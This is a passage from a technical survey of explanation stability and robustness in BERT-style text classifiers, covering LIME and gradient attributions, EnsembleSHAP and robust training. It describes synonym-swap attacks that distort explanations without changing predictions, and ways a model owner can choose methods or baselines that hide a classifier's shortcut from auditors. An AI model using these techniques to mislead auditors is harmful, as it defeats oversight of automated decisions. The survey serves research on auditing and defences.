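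The experiment shows that a change in training can affect a measure of faithfulness while barely affecting accuracy and fairness. Because the change did not reduce the bias, the experiment cannot show how a successful repair would affect explanations.

The sufficiency figures are also odd. LegalBERT reads up to 512 word fragments, so the top 1% is at most about five fragments and the top 10% about fifty. Seeing ten times as many important words should bring the prediction closer to the original, but it made almost no difference with ordinary training and moved the prediction further away with the penalty. The measure may partly reflect how each classifier reacts to a text made up almost entirely of mask markers. KernelSHAP also estimated up to 512 scores from only 128 altered copies, a problem integrated gradients does not have.

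Two other studies had more encouraging but limited results. Wang and colleagues found that attributions could still flag biased predictions after training intended to reduce a model's reliance on identity words. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) combined training on passages that people had marked as evidence with a method that suppresses demographic information inside the model. The explanations then agreed better with the marked passages, and the agreement differed less between demographic groups. This agreement measures how plausible the explanations are to people, not how faithfully they reflect the model's computation.

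Repeating the edits on the repaired classifier avoids the problem, because an edit test does not use attributions. But the original edits test only the original cues, so they will not reveal whether the repaired classifier now relies on a different shortcut. The auditor also has to test patterns that were not on the first list.

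## Explanations that change when the prediction does not

An auditor who finds "Spielberg" at the top of an explanation usually assumes that the name would still be there if the reviewer had phrased the rest slightly differently. Explanation stability is the degree to which such assumptions hold. Let E(x) be the explanation of text x, D a distance between two explanations, and S(x) the set of permitted rewrites, as in the definition of robustness. The instability at x is

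max over x′ in S(x) with f(x′) = f(x) of D(E(x), E(x′)).

The instability of an explanation is the largest distance D between the explanation of x and the explanation of any permitted rewrite that gets the same label. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) sets D to (1 − r)/2, where r is the correlation between the two lists of word scores, so D is 0 when the scores are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are perfectly negatively correlated. A search that finds a distance of 0.4 shows only that the instability is at least 0.4.

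An unstable explanation can make an auditor overlook a word that matters. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) give the example of a patient who reports a skin rash and joint pain. A classifier labelled the text "peptic ulcers", and LIME ranked "joint" third. When they changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently", the label stayed the same but "joint" fell to eleventh. A doctor who read only the top five words would no longer have seen it.

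### Three reasons for a change

The simplest cause is sampling noise, the variation between two LIME runs on the same text.

The explanation method can also overreact, by giving very different scores to two texts that the classifier handles in nearly the same way.

Finally, the classifier may really use the two texts differently. Replacing "wonderful" with "superb" in "a wonderful Spielberg film" leaves the toy classifier's answer at "positive", but "superb" contributes only 0.2 to the score, where "wonderful" contributed 1.0, so the share from "Spielberg" rises from 60% to 88%. A faithful explanation has to reflect that change.

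Ivankay and colleagues treat instability in explanations as evidence that they are unfaithful, reasoning that similar texts with the same prediction should have similar explanations. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) objects that a shared label is a very weak constraint. A network reduces a complicated calculation to one of a few classes, so quite different calculations can end in the same class.

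When a probability is near 1, even a small change in it can reflect a large change in the model's underlying score. In one of Ivankay and colleagues' examples, the probability of the correct class fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, while the correlation between the explanations was −0.07. But the logarithm of the odds, which is the score in a two-class model, fell from 4.6 to 3.5, or by about a quarter.

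An auditor can tell the causes apart with a few more queries. Running LIME again on the original text measures the sampling noise. Deleting "Spielberg" from both versions shows whether the classifier depends equally on the name in each. If the output falls by the same amount but the name's rank has changed by more than the noise, the explanation method probably caused the change.

### Why gradient explanations jump

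Many neural networks are piecewise linear, meaning their output is made up of flat pieces joined at their edges. The output is continuous, but its slope changes abruptly from one piece to the next. A gradient explanation is based on the slope, so it can change abruptly where the output hardly changes.

In a small network that computes the larger of two numbers, a and b, the explanation can change when the prediction does not. Each number measures the strength of one piece of evidence. The table gives the scores of a and b before and after a tiny change, with zero as the baseline.

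| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.01, b = 1.00 | 1.01 | 1 and 0 | 1.01 and 0 | 0.51 and 0.50 |
| a = 1.00, b = 1.01 | 1.01 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1.01 | 0.50 and 0.51 |

The output is identical, but both gradient methods move all the credit from a to b. Integrated gradients doesn't help because the whole path from zero to the input lies on the same side of the edge. The Shapley values hardly change, since they also count the effect each piece of evidence would have without the other. The gradient still correctly measures the effect of a tiny shift in the input, but it is a poor summary of the evidence the network had.

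BERT uses a smooth activation function where older networks use one with a sharp corner, so its gradient changes quickly instead of jumping. Replacing a word with a synonym also moves the word's vector much further than the 0.01 in this example, so the gradient can still change a lot.

### Searching for rewrites that change the explanation

Ivankay and colleagues built TextExplanationFooler, which adapts the TextFooler search to attack explanations. It masks each word in turn to find which ones affect the explanation most. For each of these words, it tries up to 15 near-synonyms of the same part of speech and keeps the one that changes the explanation most without changing the label. It needs the classifier's outputs and explanations but not its internals.

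The tests covered five datasets (two of film reviews and one each of news topics, fake news and Yelp ratings) and six kinds of network, including BERT, RoBERTa and older designs. The explanations were gradients, integrated gradients and, for networks that had it, attention. The search lowered the correlation between explanations more than random synonyms did in every combination. For the two gradient methods, no network was significantly more stable than the others.

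The choice of synonym mattered more than the choice of word to replace. Replacing random words with their most harmful synonyms worked almost as well as the full search, whereas replacing the right words with random synonyms worked only slightly better than chance. In attacks on BERT's predictions, choosing the right words had mattered most.

Attention in BERT and similar models was more stable than the other explanations. In BERT, attention changed more in the later layers than in the earlier ones. But stability is of little use unless the explanation is also faithful to the classifier, since an explanation that highlighted the first word of every text would be perfectly stable.

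The rewrites also have the same faults as those used to attack predictions. In the news example with a correlation of −0.07, the search replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", which changes who the story is about. In a film review, it replaced "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage". Automatic similarity scores stayed above 0.7 in most cases, but such scores had already been shown to be too high for TextFooler's rewrites. Some of the measured instability is therefore appropriate, because the explanation should change when the meaning of the text does.

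An attacker can disturb a classifier's explanations without querying it. Rewrites made for one network and explanation method also disturbed the explanations of others, though less than rewrites made for them directly. The researchers also compiled a fixed list of the most common replacements from half of the test texts and applied it to the other half without any queries, which lowered the correlations there too. The list replaces "movie" with "cinematographic", "great" with "whopping" and "reuters" with "goldman", among others, so many of the resulting texts would look strange to a reader.

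### How much of the change is LIME's own noise

Burger and colleagues tested how much LIME's explanations vary when the text stays the same. They changed only the number of copies, using between 1,000 and 7,000, and compared the results with those for the default of 5,000. The average similarity was 84.0% for descriptions of symptoms, 82.0% for short tweets and 71.5% for IMDB reviews. Long texts need more copies because LIME has more words to score. An earlier study of LIME's stability used only 500 copies, and Burger and colleagues argue that this greatly exaggerated the instability.

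They then built XAIFooler, which searches for rewrites that change LIME's explanation more than this noise does. The rewrites must keep the predicted label and leave the highest-ranked words unchanged, since replacing one with a synonym would automatically change the list of top words. XAIFooler can replace up to a tenth of the words, or up to three in a short text. The table shows what share of the top words in LIME's explanations of BERT stayed at the top.

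| Texts | Average length | Top words compared | LIME run again | Random synonyms | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 230 | 5 | 83% | 80% | 72% |
| Symptoms | 29 | 3 | 85% | 80% | 74% |
| Tweets | 11 | 2 | 87% | 75% | 71% |

On IMDB reviews, the attack displaced 28% of the top words, but running LIME again on the same text displaced 17%, so more than half of the apparent damage could be noise. The attack had a larger effect on ranking. The measure of how far the top words moved was 5.66 with noise alone and 11.44 with the attack.

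Random synonyms displaced only slightly more top words than noise did, except in tweets, where three replacements can be over a quarter of the text. The random-synonym column is the relevant one for an auditor worried about ordinary differences in wording, and the last column is relevant when someone is trying to hide something.

Unnatural wording explains some of the attack's effect. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, roughly doubled on the reviews and tweets and quadrupled on the symptoms.

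LIME's treatment of repeated words may also create instability. In a tweet that already contained "thinking", XAIFooler changed "think" to "thinking", and that word rose from fifth place to first in LIME's ranking, above "liberals". LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, so after the replacement it scored the two words as one, which probably raised the score. Scoring each occurrence separately would avoid this.

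### How the measure changes the verdict

Stability also depends on how one compares two explanations. Suppose LIME's top five words for a film review and its rewrite are:

- Original: Spielberg, wonderful, gripping, cast, ending
- Rewrite: Spielberg, superb, thrilling, cast, ending

The lists are the same apart from two synonyms. The Jaccard index divides the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across both, which gives 3/7, or 0.43. If an attack counts as successful when the similarity is below 0.50, this one would have succeeded, although a reader would learn the same thing from both lists.

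Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, give partial credit for synonyms. If each synonym pair here is worth 0.9, the similarity becomes (3 + 0.9 + 0.9)/7, or 0.69, so the attack fails. Their formula is still rather strict because the denominator counts both members of each pair. Counting each pair once would give 4.8/5, or 0.96.

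Other measures take account of order. Rank-biased overlap compares the top word of each list, then the top two, the top three and so on, and gives each comparison less weight than the one before:

RBO = (1 − p) · Σ over d of p^(d−1) · (words shared by the top d) / d.

A small p puts most of the weight on the first few words. If scores are scaled so that identical lists score 1, the example scores 0.74 at p = 0.5 without credit for synonyms and 0.97 with it. Burger and colleagues chose this measure for XAIFooler because it gives higher ranks more weight and can compare lists that contain different words or have different lengths.

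The 2025 paper attacked LIME's explanations of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, running a separate search guided by each similarity measure. It then recalculated the successes with credit for synonyms. The table shows how often the similarity fell to the 50% threshold.

| Measure | Tweets | Tweets, with credit | Symptoms | Symptoms, with credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 88% | 0% | 98% | 8% |
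| Spearman's footrule (how far words move) | 83% | 2% | 92% | 0% |
| Kendall's distance | 100% | 86% | 100% | 96% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 7% | 0% | 8% | 0% |

LIME looks very unstable or almost perfectly stable depending on the row and column of the table. The results for Kendall's distance are the least informative. This distance normally counts pairs of words whose order has been reversed, but the paper's formula counts the positions at which the two lists differ. Moving the last word of a list to the front therefore counts as a difference at every position, so LIME's sampling noise alone can produce a "success".

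The credit for synonyms may be too generous because it is based on the similarity of word vectors, which can be high for words that are related but not interchangeable. The figures with credit may therefore understate the instability, though those without it probably overstate it. Rank-biased overlap with p = 0.5 is the least affected, presumably because it gives most weight to the top words, which the attack mostly leaves unchanged.

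### How the search changes the verdict

A better search can find instability that a weaker one misses. Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, compared the greedy search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of ten rewrites, combines the best ones and makes further random replacements for up to ten generations. On symptom descriptions, with similarity measured by rank-biased overlap (p = 0.5), the genetic algorithm reduced the similarity to 30% in 45% of cases, compared with 9% for the greedy search. With the Jaccard index and a threshold of 40%, the greedy search did better, succeeding in 65% of cases compared with 50%. Each dataset supplied only about twenty texts, so small differences mean little, and the genetic algorithm took about 250% more time.

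Sometimes replacing a single word was enough to change the explanation. When the algorithm changed "really" to "truly" in "I've been feeling really sick", the similarity of the explanations fell to 49%. The greedy search had the same effect when it changed "sweating a lot" to "sweating a batches". In another text, it replaced "knees" with "hips", which changes the symptoms.

A similarity of 49% may reflect only a small change in the explanation, because with p = 0.5 half of the weight is on the top word. If only the first two words trade places, the similarity falls to about 50%. When their scores are close, running LIME again on the same text could have the same effect. A search that tries many rewrites and keeps the one with the lowest similarity will also tend to pick rewrites for which LIME's random copies happened to be unusual. Explaining the chosen rewrite again with fresh copies,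 and counting only the change that remains, corrects for this.

### Attributions with a guarantee

EnsembleSHAP, which Wang and Jia published in March 2026, offers a proof about explanations where these searches offer only examples. It applies to classifiers that vote over copies of a text with random words hidden, as RanMASK does. The score of word i for the winning label is

αᵢ = (1/n) · (share of the copies showing word i that voted for the label),

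where n is the number of words in the text.

Suppose the toy classifier votes on copies of "a wonderful Spielberg film" that each show two of the four words. It votes "positive" on five of the six copies, all except "a film", which scores zero. All three copies that show "wonderful" get a "positive" vote, so the word's score is 1/4 × 3/3 = 0.25, and "Spielberg" gets the same. "A" and "film" each appear in three copies, two of them positive, so each word gets 1/4 × 2/3 ≈ 0.167. The four scores add up to 5/6, the share of positive votes.

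"A" and "film" get substantial scores although they express nothing, because the method divides the credit for each copy's vote equally among the copy's visible words. Wang and Jia accept this because they care about the order of the words, and they prove that the Shapley values of the vote give the same order. The explanation also describes the voting classifier, not the original one. "Spielberg" ties with "wonderful" here because either word is enough to win a copy's vote.

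EnsembleSHAP's guarantee covers a different danger from instability. An attacker may flip the label by changing a few words, chosen to rank low in the explanation. EnsembleSHAP certifies that if changing at most T words flips the label, at least a certain number of those words will be among the e highest-ranked words. Suppose "positive" leads by 80% of the votes to 20%. To reverse the result, the attacker must switch the votes of at least 30% of the copies, and a copy can switch only if it contains a changed word. The switched votes raise the changed words' scores for the new label, which makes it hard to keep those words low in the ranking.

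This certificate does not guarantee that the explanation stays the same when the label does, but its proof implies a limited form of stability. If someone replaces "film" in the example, only one of the three copies that show "Spielberg" can change its vote, so the name's score can change by at most a third of its maximum. In a 43-word news item with nine words visible, one replacement can change another word's score by at most 19% of its maximum, but two words with similar scores could still switch order.

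Voting takes most of the computing time. Wang and Jia used 1,000 copies of each text for ordinary explanations and 10,000 for the certificates, which hold with 99% confidence. After the votes are collected, computing the scores takes about 0.03 seconds and a certificate takes less than half a second. Accuracy is also lower with 80% of the words hidden, at 85.5% on IMDB and 91.0% on AG News, compared with 89.4% and 94.2% for the ordinary BERT classifiers that Ivankay and colleagues trained. The certificate is stronger when the list of top words is longer and weaker when the attacker may change more words.

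### When the owner and the auditor want different things

So far, the person trying to change the explanation has been the author of the text. Whoever controls a model can also make its explanations misleading, which Sarpong and Commey describe as a well-documented danger. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, ask what this means for audits. Post-hoc explanations come from a separate method, such as LIME, applied after the classifier has made its decision.

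Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative contexts from adversarial ones. A newspaper's developers who check their own topic classifier want the most informative explanation they can get, and if one method is unhelpful they will try another. A company whose classifier has rejected a job application would prefer an explanation that leaves nothing to challenge, because the applicant may use it to contest the decision. Bordt and colleagues argue that most situations in which the law calls for explanations are adversarial.

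Their argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation helps someone contest a decision, or do better next time, only if it is true.
2. A complicated classifier has no unique true reason for a decision, and different reasonable choices of method give different answers.
3. In an adversarial context, the owner makes those choices and has an interest in the outcome.
4. The owner can therefore select a harmless explanation without computing anything incorrectly, and an outsider will find it hard to object.

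The owner can choose the explanation method, its settings, the data or baseline used for comparison, and to some extent the classifier itself, since many classifiers are about equally accurate. To illustrate the choice of method, the researchers applied four methods to a single decision by a model that predicts income from a table of personal details. One method gave a large score to the first item in the table, while another ranked the ninth item highest.

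The owner of the toy film classifier can easily hide its reliance on "Spielberg" by using integrated gradients with "a Spielberg film" as the baseline. The name then receives a score of exactly zero and "wonderful" receives the entire attribution, even though every score is computed correctly.

Bordt and colleagues also argue that an examiner with little access to the classifier can check at most whether an explanation is consistent with the decision. If the examiner has enough access to test more, they could examine the decisions directly, which would make the explanations redundant. Bordt and colleagues conclude that where society is unwilling to give the owner any discretion, it should forbid black-box models and require models that people can interpret directly or that are otherwise constrained.

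One reply is to restrict the owner's choices, which *ExpProof* (2025) does with cryptography. The owner commits to one model, and a zero-knowledge proof then shows, without revealing the model, that the owner computed each explanation correctly with a method fixed in advance. The owner can no longer use one model for decisions and another for explanations, or pick a convenient method afterwards. This addresses much of the fourth step, but the owner can still choose a classifier that looks harmless under the agreed method, and the proof cannot make that method faithful or stable.

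*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* gives the auditor the tasks of checking that an organisation's algorithms obey the law and that the organisation is not disguising how they work. It presents what it calls the first defence for audits that rely on methods such as LIME. Like Bordt and colleagues, the paper assumes that the owner may cheat, but it rejects the conclusion that explanations are therefore useless.

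The claim that explanations become redundant is the weakest part of the argument. An examiner who can query a classifier freely still has to decide which edits to test, and explanations can suggest them, as LIME did for the Amazon review.

For this purpose, the examiner should compute the explanations instead of accepting the owner's. The examiner can then try several methods, settings and baselines, and rerun each to measure its noise. Checking a false lead takes only a few queries. Explanations can still miss a shortcut, particularly if the owner built the classifier to hide it, so finding none in the explanations does not prove that the classifier has none. If the owner refuses to allow queries, the examiner has only the explanations the owner chose to supply, and the objection of Bordt and colleagues applies fully.

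## Whether robustness and explainability improve each other

Examining robustness and explainability together would be most useful if improving one also improved the other. Li, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction*, think it should. They reason that nobody can trust the explanations of a classifier whose answer changes under small perturbations, so a model that produces helpful explanations should also be more robust.

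The toy film classifier shows that an explainable classifier isn't necessarily robust. Its table of weights explains every answer completely, yet replacing "wonderful" with "superb" can still change the answer. Any link between explainability and robustness must come from the way networks learn, and only experiments can establish it. These experiments define a better explanation in different ways. Some measure whether explanations agree with people's reasons, others whether they are consistent between similar texts, and others whether they are faithful to the classifier.

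### The geometry behind the claim

The idea that robustness and explainability improve each other began with image classifiers. An ordinary network's gradient, mapped over a photograph of a dog, looks like noise, but parts of the dog are visible in the map from an adversarially trained network. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues explained this with a linear classifier in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019).

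Let x be the list of pixel values and z the list of weights. The score is z·x, the sum of each pixel value times its weight, and its sign decides the class. The smallest change to the picture that reaches the boundary between the classes has length

distance = |z·x| / ‖z‖.

The researchers define the alignment between the picture and the gradient g as

alignment = |x·g| / ‖g‖.

The gradient of z·x is z, so the two quantities are equal. For example, suppose a picture has two pixels with values 3 and 4. A classifier with weights (1, 0) uses only the first pixel, and the boundary is 3 units from the picture. With weights (3, 4), the boundary is 5 units away, the largest distance possible for this picture, and the gradient map is identical to the picture.

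The equality is less exact in real networks for two reasons. First, a constant b added by the network changes the distance to |z·x + b| / ‖z‖ but doesn't change the alignment. Second, the gradient varies between inputs, so the gradient at the picture may not describe the boundary further away. Etmann and colleagues trained networks of varying robustness on handwritten digits and on photographs. Median alignment rose with median robustness in both cases, though it levelled off for the digits. The relation was weaker for individual images and strongest in the networks that behaved most linearly.

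They also warn against equating alignment with interpretability. A digit's background pixels have the value zero, so a map that correctly marks where an extra stroke would have changed the digit does not increase x·g by doing so.

### From pixels to words

The equality holds exactly for the toy film classifier if x contains a 1 for each word present and a 0 for each word absent. But relying on a shortcut can increase both the distance and the alignment. For "a wonderful Spielberg film", the score is 2.5 and ‖z‖ is 2.22, so both quantities are 1.13. If a developer sets the weight of "Spielberg" to zero, the score falls to 1.0 and ‖z‖ to 1.64, and both quantities drop to 0.61. The classifier then has better grounds for its decision but is less robust and less aligned on this review. The distance also allows for changes that no writer could make, such as removing half of a word.

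BERT's inputs are word vectors, which people don't look at, so a gradient that resembles the vector for "wonderful" means nothing to a reader. With images, a gradient map that resembles a photograph may help a viewer.

Part of the argument may still apply to text. Training against small shifts in the word vectors makes the output change more evenly around each text. The gradient at the text should then describe the output over a wider area, and gradient-based scores should better predict the effect of a larger edit, such as deleting a word. Because this claim is about faithfulness, researchers can test it without asking whether anyone finds the explanations clear.

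### Training for good explanations

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tested the reverse direction, again on images. They trained networks to have gradients that match a target map, using the loss

L − λ₁ · cos(g, target) + λ₂ · ‖g‖.

L is the usual classification loss. The cosine term rewards a gradient that points in the same direction as the target, and the last term keeps the gradient small. The best targets were SmoothGrad maps from an adversarially trained network. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One attack limited the total change to an image, and the other limited the change to each pixel.

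| Training | No attack | Limit on total change | Limit per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
| Maps from a robust network | 85.7% | 63.7% | 46.6% |
| The same maps with shuffled pixels | 85.7% | 58.2% | 29.2% |
| Maps from an ordinary network | 84.4% | 53.8% | 28.0% |
| Small gradients only, no maps | 85.4% | 59.0% | 32.3% |
| Adversarial training | 90.3% | 75.1% | 59.4% |

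Shuffled maps have no interpretable content, yet they produced 46 of the 52 points gained against the attack with a limit on total change, so most of that gain must come from keeping the gradients small. Against the per-pixel attack, shuffled maps produced 28 of the 46 points gained, so the content of the maps mattered more there.

The useful maps came from a network that was already robust, so the new network may have copied some of its robustness. Noack and colleagues reply that smoothing the maps raised accuracy under the per-pixel attack from 39.9% to 46.6%, even though the source network was the same. That is reasonable evidence that the quality of the maps matters. But maps from an ordinary network did no better than shuffled ones, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer could get robustness from explanations without first having a robust network. The researchers say the method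 is not a practical defence.

*Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, January 2026) makes a stronger claim, calling interpretability and robustness "mutually reinforcing". Its method uses LIME to flag image features that look irrelevant or have unstable scores, masks those features, penalises the network's gradients on them, trains on adversarial examples, and repeats the cycle. Because the cycle includes adversarial training, an overall gain does not show how much LIME contributed. The paper's formula for the smallest harmful change also ignores the flagged features completely, although training only makes their gradients small. Their small effects can add up when an attack shifts thousands of pixel values at once. These experiments, too, used only images.

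### Rationales from a robust classifier

For text, Li, Hu and colleagues built AT-BMC, which labels a text and extracts a rationale at the same time. One BERT network feeds both a classifier and an extractor, and the extractor learns from passages that people marked as grounds for the label. The adversarial training adds copies of the texts with different names, places and numbers outside the marked passages, and it also shifts the word vectors in directions that harm the model's predictions. A separate "boundary" term in the loss, unrelated to robustness, teaches the extractor to match the start of each passage with its end.

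The researchers measured rationales by token F1, which combines the share of extracted words that people had marked with the share of marked words that the model extracted. They removed one component at a time, using film reviews and MultiRC, a set of questions about short passages:

| Version | Accuracy, film reviews | F1, film reviews | F1, MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94.0 | 50.6 | 57.3 |
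| Without altered texts | 93.5 | 48.0 | 55.5 |
| Without vector shifts | 93.6 | 48.1 | 55.5 |
| Without either | 93.1 | 47.7 | 54.7 |
| Without the boundary term | 93.8 | 47.4 | 55.7 |

Adversarial training raised F1 on film reviews by 2.9 points, which Li and colleagues present as evidence that robust models lead to better rationales. The gain is probably real, because the figures are averages over three training runs that differed by about half a point.

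The gains may have simpler explanations. Only 1,200 of the training reviews had marked passages, and the altered copies added 1,198 more, almost doubling the examples the extractor could learn from. The vector shifts add no texts, but they discourage overfitting, and classification accuracy also rose. The boundary term helped the film-review rationales slightly more than adversarial training did. The researchers also did not attack the reduced versions, so the results don't show whether F1 rose and fell with robustness.

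Even a clear link between robustness and explainability would only concern plausibility, because F1 measures how closely the extracted passages match the ones people marked. The extractor learns to imitate human marking, and the classifier does not read the extracted passage. AT-BMC could therefore extract "a wonderful film" from a review that it labelled positive because of the director's name.

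The paper's main robustness result needs correcting. It reports that the success rate of the PWWS attack fell from 96.67% for ordinary BERT to 26.92% for AT-BMC, in a test on 100 reviews. AT-BMC classified 38 of the reviews correctly after the attack, so it must have classified only 38 / (1 − 0.2692) = 52 correctly before it. The results for two other attacks also imply 52. But the model was 94% accurate on the full test set, so something probably went wrong when the researchers set up the attack.

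Accuracy under attack avoids the faulty starting point, and it still favours AT-BMC:

| Attack | Ordinary BERT | AT-BMC |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1% | 22% |
| TextBugger | 9% | 38% |
| PWWS | 3% | 38% |

These figures are also unreliable. A model that starts with 52 of 100 correct may have been giving most reviews the same label, which would make its answers hard to change without making it a better classifier. The experiment would need repeating before anyone relied on the size of the improvement.

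### Making a word and its synonym count equally

Chen and Ji looked at whether a classifier gives the same reasons for a text and its altered copy. Their method, FLAT, gives every word w in the vocabulary an importance φ(w) between 0 and 1. During training, the program keeps each word with probability φ(w) and hides it otherwise. In use, it multiplies the word's vector by φ(w). Training minimises

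L_pred + γ · Σ |φ(w) − φ(w′)|.

L_pred is the loss on the original and altered texts, and the sum covers every replaced word w and its substitute w′. If "wonderful" has an importance of 0.9 and "superb" 0.3, the pair adds 0.6γ to the loss, so training brings the two values closer. Another setting, β, keeps the importance of every word from moving towards 1. The program attacks the classifier, trains it on the results, and repeats this three to five times.

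To measure consistency, the researchers ranked the words of each text by integrated gradients and compared the rankings before and after an attack. Kendall's tau is the share of word pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The results for BERT under TextFooler were:

| Texts | Accuracy under attack: ordinary | Adversarial training | FLAT | Kendall's tau: ordinary | Adversarial training | FLAT |
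|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 12.4% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| IMDB | 3.8% | 23.3% | 28.4% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| AG News | 11.8% | 30.7% | 32.3% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| TREC (types of question) | 37.6% | 40.0% | 55.0% | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

On AG News, adversarial training made BERT far more robust but its explanations less consistent. The share of word pairs that kept their order in the explanation's ranking fell from about 70% to 63%. Across four kinds of network, four datasets and two attacks, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack in all 32 comparisons, but tau, which measures the consistency of explanations, rose in 14, stayed the same in 6 and fell in 12. Most of the rises were in older types of network. For BERT and DeBERTa, a later model of the same family, tau fell in 9 of 16 comparisons.

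These averages include texts whose predicted label changed under attack. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, argue that a faithful explanation should change in such cases, because the attack has changed the model's reasoning. A classifier with fewer changed labels should therefore have a higher tau even if its explanations are no better in other respects. That weakens the evidence from the 14 rises and makes the 12 falls more surprising. The falls may have occurred because attacks have to alter more of the text when the classifier is robust. TextFooler had to change 24% of the words for AT-BMC, compared with 10% for ordinary BERT. If the same happened here, the robust classifiers' explanations had to stay the same despite larger changes to the text.

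FLAT had higher accuracy under attack than adversarial training in all 32 comparisons, and its tau was always higher than the ordinary classifier's. The higher tau is unsurprising, since FLAT trains words and their substitutes to have equal importance. But removing the importance term also lowered an LSTM's accuracy under attack on SST-2 from 17.8% to 10.0%. This is the best evidence from text that constraining the importance a classifier gives to words can make its predictions more robust.

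This result comes from one network on one dataset, though, and the gain may be partly noise, because FLAT with both γ and β at zero is almost the same as adversarial training, yet the two scored 8.4% and 12.4%. The importance values are also part of the classifier's calculation, whereas LIME or integrated gradients would explain the classifier from outside. FLAT therefore shows that changing how a classifier weighs synonyms can make it more robust, much as one would expect from the toy classifier.

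A classifier's reasons can be consistent without being good. In one example, TextFooler changed "jacquot's tosca is a treat" to "jacquot's tosca is a cure". The adversarially trained LSTM classified both as positive, but the most important word for its prediction changed from "treat" to "is". Chen and Ji prefer the model trained with FLAT, which relied on corresponding words in both sentences. But "cure" is not praise for a film, so a classifier that handles it the same way as "treat" has learned something wrong about the word.

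### Whether robust classifiers have more faithful explanations

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, found that adversarial training made LIME's explanations look more faithful. Comprehensiveness, averaged over deletions of up to ten words, was higher for adversarially trained BERT than for ordinary BERT on three sentiment datasets. The pattern was the same for RoBERTa, but the differences were smaller.

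*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) presents REGEX, a training method with two parts. The robustness part penalises large gradients and trains against harmful shifts in the word vectors. The explanation part trains the model's attention to match its integrated gradients. Removing the robustness part harmed the explanations much more than removing the explanation part did. On SST, explanations from DeepLift, which compares activity inside the network with activity for a reference input, scored 0.52 for comprehensiveness with the full method, 0.44 without the explanation part and 0.17 without the robustness part.

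Li and colleagues include explanations that rank the words at random as a useful control. The table compares ordinary training with REGEX. They rescale sufficiency so that higher is better, as it is for comprehensiveness.

| Texts and explanation | Sufficiency: ordinary | REGEX | Comprehensiveness: ordinary | REGEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random words | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
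| Film reviews, integrated gradients | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Film reviews, DeepLift | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Instrument reviews, random words | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Instrument reviews, integrated gradients | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Instrument reviews, DeepLift | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

On film reviews, integrated gradients and DeepLift both improved much more than random words did. On Amazon reviews of musical instruments, the sufficiency of integrated gradients more than tripled, but so did that of random words, because the classifier's prediction had become more stable when most of the text was removed, whichever words remained. The comprehensiveness of integrated gradients fell on the Amazon reviews, which contradicts the abstract's statement that REGEX improves these measures "in all settings". DeepLift still improved more than random words did on this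 dataset. Robustness training can therefore improve these scores, but the improvement depends on the explanation method and the data.

In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) object to using such scores to compare classifiers at all. They give the example of a film review containing "The beautiful images and solemn words", which a classifier called positive with 99% probability. Masking the three most important words, "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", lowered the probability to 72%, but masking "The" and "and" as well raised it to 95%. Their measure, fidelity, is higher the sooner masking changes the label. The label never changed, so the explanation got the lowest possible score even though it identified the right words.

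They trained 32 BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on adversarial examples, one for each combination of network, dataset and attack, and measured fidelity on unaltered texts. They concluded that adversarial training has no consistent effect, but in their results the effect differed by dataset. Fidelity rose by between 11 and 82 points for all 16 classifiers of toxic comments, and moved by less than 4 points for the other 16, which classified film reviews and tweets about climate change.

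The rise in fidelity scores for toxic comments after adversarial training is not necessarily an improvement, because the classifiers may have become more easily confused by masked text. About 91% of the Wikipedia comments in one of the two toxicity datasets were harmless. Masking words can hardly make a harmless comment toxic, so a classifier that keeps labelling it harmless is right, but it gets a low fidelity score. Before adversarial training, RoBERTa kept its label throughout the masking for 86% of these harmless comments.

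Crothers and colleagues recommend using masking scores only to compare explanations of the same classifier. This is a serious problem here, because testing whether robust classifiers have more faithful explanations requires comparing different classifiers. The random control in REGEX removes only part of the difficulty, since masking the most important words may produce stranger inputs for one classifier than for another.

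### Where the two properties conflict

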